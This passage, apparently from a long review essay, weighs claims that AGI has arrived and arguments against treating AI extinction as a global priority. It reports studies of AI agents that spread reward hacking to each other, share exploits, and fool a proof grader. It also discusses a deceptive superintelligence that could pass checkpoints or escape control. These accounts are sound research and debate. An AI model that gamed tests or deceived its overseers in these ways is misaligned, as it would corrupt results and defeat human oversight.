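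Bender and Hanna (2023) went through the essay line by line in their podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Alex Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They complained that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig assume AGI exists and then ask why people won't admit it. They argued that most of the "tasks" in the essay's list are really one task, continuing a string of text, and that users who read the output as an explanation or a decision supply the meaning themselves. They also argued that nobody can test an "everything machine", and that anyone who claims to have built one has the burden of proof.

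They are right about the burden of proof. The point about users is persuasive for open-ended output such as advice, where a reader can easily find more in a text than is there. It is much less persuasive when someone can check the answer, because a generous reading can't make a wrong multiplication result correct. No test can cover everything, but researchers can measure how many kinds of task a system does well.

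A group at Google DeepMind that included Legg proposed to do that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the yes-or-no question with grades on two scales, one for how wide a range of tasks a system covers and one for how well it does them. The performance grades above "No AI" are:

| Level | Performance on most tasks in the range |
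|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues discuss the essay by name and agree that generality is crucial. But they say that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to count. They rated the frontier models of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" overall, with "Competent" performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. No model had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level they thought closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

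### How much of this is about the word

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agreed with Morris and colleagues that the models covered a wide range of tasks, and admitted that the models had many flaws. The two groups differed mainly over how well a system must perform before it should be called AGI without qualification. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which is close to what Morris and colleagues produced. That preference is hard to reconcile with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's headline that AGI is already here.

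They also appealed to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", but "AGI" was already a technical term. Morris and colleagues trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the claim, argues that people adopted "AGI" to mean something beyond ordinary AI and often use it interchangeably with superintelligence. People who hear that AGI has arrived will therefore expect more than a chatbot with fairly general abilities.

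Psychologists define general intelligence differently, based on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have mostly debated AGI without referring to this definition. Others doubt that even humans are general. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), we can handle only a tiny share of possible problems and feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both sides could be right, since the paper describes real brains while Hassabis and Musk describe idealised ones.

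But the disagreement with Marcus was partly a factual one about whether the models of 2023 could do nearly any language-based task competently, and Marcus was right that they could not.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Agüera y Arcas returned to the claim in 2025, including in an essay for Nature that November. *AI Is Evolving*, which he wrote with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, makes the claim more cautiously, saying that AGI "may already be here". The two doubt that there is any threshold to cross. They think an AI researcher from 2002 who met a current model would call it AGI without hesitation, and that people have since switched from comparing AI with any one person to comparing it with everyone. They concede that a human expert can still beat the models in nearly any field, but argue that no single person has the same breadth, so individual humans are now "less 'general'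 than AI models".

Their evidence included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by nearly 1,000 experts on subjects such as Palmyrene inscriptions and the tendons of hummingbirds. They suspected that a typical person would score close to zero, while the best models at the time scored between 3.3% and 18.8%. This is a fair point about breadth of knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of the ability to cope with something new, which was the core of the case in 2023.

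The later version draws on Agüera y Arcas's view that brains are literally computers, which he stated in the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). If they are, a machine could in principle do what a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system it would require. Benchmark scores can't settle this dispute directly, but each new AI ability makes it harder to say which part of AGI is impossible.

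In February 2026 four scholars at UC San Diego reached a similar conclusion in a Nature commentary: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they argue that we shouldn't require a machine to be perfect or to master every field before we call it intelligent, because we don't require this of people. They describe three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

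Philosophers were divided. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to ask for abilities that need a body. Will Conner thought they had too quickly dismissed the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. They had argued that an oracle that speaks only when asked a question can still be intelligent. That seems right about intelligence but less obviously right about *general* intelligence, since people use theirs partly to decide what to do next.

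Agüera y Arcas and Manyika compared AI to an aeroplane, which flies even though its wings don't work like a bird's. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) preferred a different comparison, in which someone fires a projectile from a huge cannon, compares its path with a bird's and announces that they have achieved flight. The commenter wanted to judge machines by whether they can work within the energy and space a human uses. That would be a good measure of efficiency, but it wouldn't change which problems the machine can solve.

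*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes the more practical objection that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. Developers can often game a benchmark, so the most informative tests are the ones that are hard to prepare for.

### Two tests from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this type. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored under 1%.

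People make mistakes when they do this, but often correct them later. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses 144 recordings of people thinking aloud as they played. The players settled on 15 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, and later corrected 11 of them. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white endpoint was enough.

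The scores from March are strong evidence against the statement that individual people had become less general than the models. They don't strictly contradict the 2023 essay, because its claim covered only tasks that someone can describe in words, and nobody describes the task in these games. But that condition excluded the ability to work out what the task is, which seems to be a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

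By November most of the gap had closed, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, which suggests that the test setup can matter a great deal. Even the lower score is far above those from March, and it makes the claim of generality much stronger for the models of 2026 than for those of 2023. It also weakens the ENIAC comparison, which implies that the early models were already general and needed only to become faster and more reliable.

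Models and people also remain good at different things. *FlowBench* (2026) compares them on spatial questions about real scenes. When asked whether objects lay within a given distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. People also tended to answer as if nothing had moved when a movement had changed the answer. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the figures are only indicative. Still, they fit Easwaran's suggestion that some systems have a different range from ours, neither more general nor less.

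A model can score very well on single tries and still be inconsistent on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 such easy questions, from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

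Reliability matters more for long jobs than for single questions. If each step had a 97% chance of success and nobody checked the work, a job of 20 independent steps would succeed about 54% of the time. Real systems can check their work, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why Marcus and Morris wanted reliability in the definition. An employer handing a job to a system needs to know how often it will fail, and a list of the topics, tasks and languages it can handle doesn't include that.

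## The case against making AI extinction a global priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the field's top experts signed it. That July, Agüera y Arcas published a reply in Noema with Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, three AI researchers from Montreal. Three months later, he argued in the same magazine that AGI had arrived.

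In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a milder argument than the title suggests. They accept that a superintelligence that acted against us could wipe out humanity, but consider this extremely unlikely. They think some research on the risk is worthwhile and object only to ranking the risk with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They also accept that flawed and not very intelligent AI could kill millions of people, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

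### Three ways to wipe out a species

Richards and colleagues dispute the argument that a superintelligence would destroy us because more intelligent species naturally destroy less intelligent ones. They say intelligence doesn't determine which species destroy others. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

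The example refutes the simple argument, but it isn't very reassuring, because it shows that one form of life can wipe out others without trying to. Richards and colleagues also say they know of no species except humans that has driven a less intelligent one extinct. But humans are the only species far more intelligent than all the others, which makes us the closest precedent for a superintelligence.

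They say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that none of these applied to the AI of 2023.

On resources, they point out that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and cables. A superintelligence would know this and want to preserve us, since AI needs us as much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. They therefore expect AI and humans to develop a relationship that benefits both. An AI might decide it could do without people only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories.

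Such a relationship might not last. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that deals between two parties hold only when neither can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might be confident of defeating us. Its need for human labour would protect us only while that need lasted. The comparison with plants isn't entirely comforting either, because people depend on plants for oxygen and still cut down forests.

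Hunting seems the least likely route to extinction, because AI has no body to hunt with. The exception is an AI that controls weapons of mass destruction, and Richards and colleagues agree that everyone should try to stop governments from building such systems. Bengio worries more about biological weapons. Human attackers rarely use them because a pathogen can infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter a machine.

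Richards and colleagues wrote that AI's carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of construction or transport, and that its energy efficiency would probably improve dramatically. Agüera y Arcas has since become less confident that efficiency will be enough. In a Japanese interview for Nikkei Business Special, which Google sponsored, he recalls attending a conference in Kyoto about two years earlier, convinced that researchers would make AI at least a thousand times more energy-efficient. Then it occurred to him that more efficient AI would attract more use, and that demand might grow faster than the electricity supply. He now leads Project Suncatcher, Google's research into putting solar-powered data centres in space. His change of view undermines one of the essay's reasons for not worrying, though it doesn't make AI's effect on the climate an extinction-level threat.

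The three routes also describe how extinctions have happened so far. A new kind of agent could find a new route, so the list can't show that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction.

### Would people notice the checkpoints?

The essay therefore depends heavily on "checkpoints", visible steps toward extinction at which people could intervene. The main ones are a fully automated supply chain and autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues count the expansion of computing infrastructure as another, since "data centers do not build themselves". If they are right, extinction need not be a priority now, because we will see the danger approaching.

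Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after. They think the later ones are nearly useless. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, store copies of itself in many places and persuade people to help it. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause.)

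A superintelligence with money and stolen passwords would still need people to run the power stations, but it could pay them without revealing who their employer was. It would then have their labour without needing their consent to its plans, and the checkpoints work only if people understand what they are being asked to do. To counter manipulation, Richards and colleagues proposed teaching people about AI and building protective software, much as companies now do against phishing. That is sensible protection against today's scammers, but they had assumed for the sake of argument that the AI was better than humans at almost everything, presumably including persuasion.

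The earlier checkpoints look more useful, but they would work only if people recognised a dangerous system and then agreed not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, because new abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly and no leading company joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Bengio adds that engineers design how a model learns rather than what it learns, so hidden intentions and deception are hard to rule out. A deceptive system could pass every checkpoint by behaving well whenever someone was checking.

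*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without deception or a rogue AI. It starts from a premise much like the essay's, that human labour protects humans. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy mostly produces what people want. Governments need citizens to work and pay taxes, which gives them a reason to listen.

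If AI did the work more cheaply than people, companies would have to adopt it or lose to competitors that had. Workers would lose income and bargaining power. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, while the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose all control over their institutions, and possibly the means to survive. Each step might look like ordinary economic growth, so there might never be a point when everyone agreed it was time to intervene.

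This is a serious problem for the idea of checkpoints, though it partly supports the essay's priorities. Richards and colleagues wanted more attention to automation and the concentration of wealth, which is where Kulveit and colleagues think the danger begins. Kulveit and colleagues' account is also only a scenario, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

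AI has not yet passed the main checkpoint, since people still build and maintain the mines, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to remain slower than software, because software can be copied almost instantly. But Bengio argues that an AI as skilled as a robotics researcher would speed robotics up. AI has become much better at helping with AI research since 2023, so the early pace of robotics is a poor guide to how much warning we would get.

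### Pascal's wager and the probability

Richards and colleagues argue against preparing for extinction solely because it would be so bad. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm, so the worst imaginable outcome would always come first, however unlikely. They point out that we don't treat asteroids this way. A large asteroid could wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on deflecting one because a strike is improbable.

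Bengio replies that the comparison works only for tiny probabilities. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. The argument also doesn't need to assume an infinite loss, since the death of eight billion people is bad enough to matter in an ordinary calculation of expected loss.

Suppose a programme could remove one hundredth of the extinction risk, whatever that risk is. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the number of lives it would save on average is:

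| Assumed probability of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000,000 |
| 5% | 4,000,000 |
| 0.38% | 304,000 |
| One in a million | 80 |

The 0.38% estimate comes from a group of superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, and is listed in EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. If the same money could certainly save 100,000 lives in some other way, the AI programme would be the better choice at any probability above 0.125%. That includes even the superforecasters' estimate, but at one in a million the programme would be a far worse choice.

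But the programme's effectiveness matters just as much. If it removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 12.5%, and the other programme would be the better choice even at a probability of 10%. Richards and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that predicting a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing concrete to do. The argument about effectiveness is better than the comparison with Pascal because it could still be right if the risk were large.

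They don't give a probability. They ask why anyone who finds the risk plausible wouldn't stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and suggest that most researchers' reluctance shows they don't believe in the risk. This doesn't follow, because someone can think that climate change may be catastrophic and still oppose bombing coal plants on the grounds that violence is wrong and probably wouldn't work. The essay also expected most researchers to reject tight government control. Politicians are now considering it, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

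Several prominent researchers now give estimates far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, supported him. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that could include outcomes short of extinction.

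Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual, manageable transition, has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and people who fear extinction are probably more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune only that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. But the claim that the probability is tiny is also a judgement, and the essay's evidence for it is weak.

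Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). Richards and colleagues had likewise written in the essay that AI "as it stands" was no clear and present threat to human existence. But Hubinger worries that AI may soon improve itself enough to become one, whereas they expected the threat to take a long time to develop, with plenty of warning.

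### Finite attention

The remaining argument is that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so work on extinction takes time away from work on surveillance, biased software and job losses. Richards and colleagues think that worrying about extinction may get in the way of dealing with present harms, but that dealing with present harms doesn't get in the way of preventing extinction. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

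This trade-off is real, but the broader claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's current harms has held up less well. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in online experiments. DIZH reports three experiments with over 10,000 American and British participants in total. Reading dramatic warnings about the future did not reduce participants' concern about current harms, which stayed high. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of distraction in politics either. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the essay would lead us to expect.

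Neither finding settles how money and researchers' time get divided, a large part of the essay's subject. But much of the work on present harms and on extinction risk overlaps. If researchers learn to tell why a model gives its answers, they can use this to look for bias as well as deception. Richards and colleagues concede that research on ethics and on detecting manipulation would help with both kinds of risk. Bengio adds that people worried about present harms and those worried about extinction both want public oversight, so they would do better to ask for it together.

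One finding does support the essay's emphasis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. In its message tests on 1,063 people, concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Less than a year later, Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, which shows that a warning about extinction can get enormous attention. It is not yet clear whether that attention will last.

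### Cooperation and societies of agents

Agüera y Arcas has since developed the essay's remarks about mutual benefit into a broader view of evolution. According to *On Interdependence* (2026), Long Now's announcement of a public conversation on 22 October, he thinks that cooperation is as vital a force as competition and that life doesn't tend to thrive through dominance hierarchies. In a conversation with Benjamin Bratton about his book, Agüera y Arcas said that organisms merge into partnerships all the time. His examples include termites, which can eat wood only because an organism in their gut digests it for them, and viral DNA that has become part of an animal's genome.

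The viral example also shows the weakness of the analogy, since the viral DNA came from infections. Evolution produces parasites as well as partners, and even a successful partnership may leave one side unable to live independently. Cooperation is common, but we can't infer from that how humans would fare in a partnership with AI.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the idea to AI in their March paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the picture of a single mind improving itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision. They write that fear of a single superintelligence leads to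 "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist".

They propose "institutional alignment" instead. In their view, training models largely on human feedback, as developers now do, is like a parent correcting a child and can't work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A court works because judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents would need similar roles, and some would check others. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

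This is more practical than the 2023 essay's reliance on checkpoints. But even if AI is plural, it may not be safe, because the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a single mind. It is also unclear how well societies of agents work. Evans and colleagues offer Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of one, but *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that humans could control accounts there and pose as agents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents had to combine information to solve a problem. They communicated actively but often failed to reach a correct joint answer, and on the hardest tasks groups of fifty or more never succeeded.

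AI agents do seem to pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

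Those two figures come mainly from one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheating didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

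The results weaken the hope that AI agents will keep one another honest. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that was nearly always marked as rejected. So a reviewer can reject almost every cheat and still fail to stop cheating from spreading. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

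Outside such controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents corrupt each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so the board may have reinforced that tendency more than it created it.

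tbreak describes another case from a Google DeepMind preprint, in which one of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the automatic grader. The group had genuinely solved 37 problems, then used the exploit to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they could not enforce the rules. This supports Evans and colleagues' claim that agents need institutions, and suggests that those institutions will need the power to throw out false results as well as detect them.
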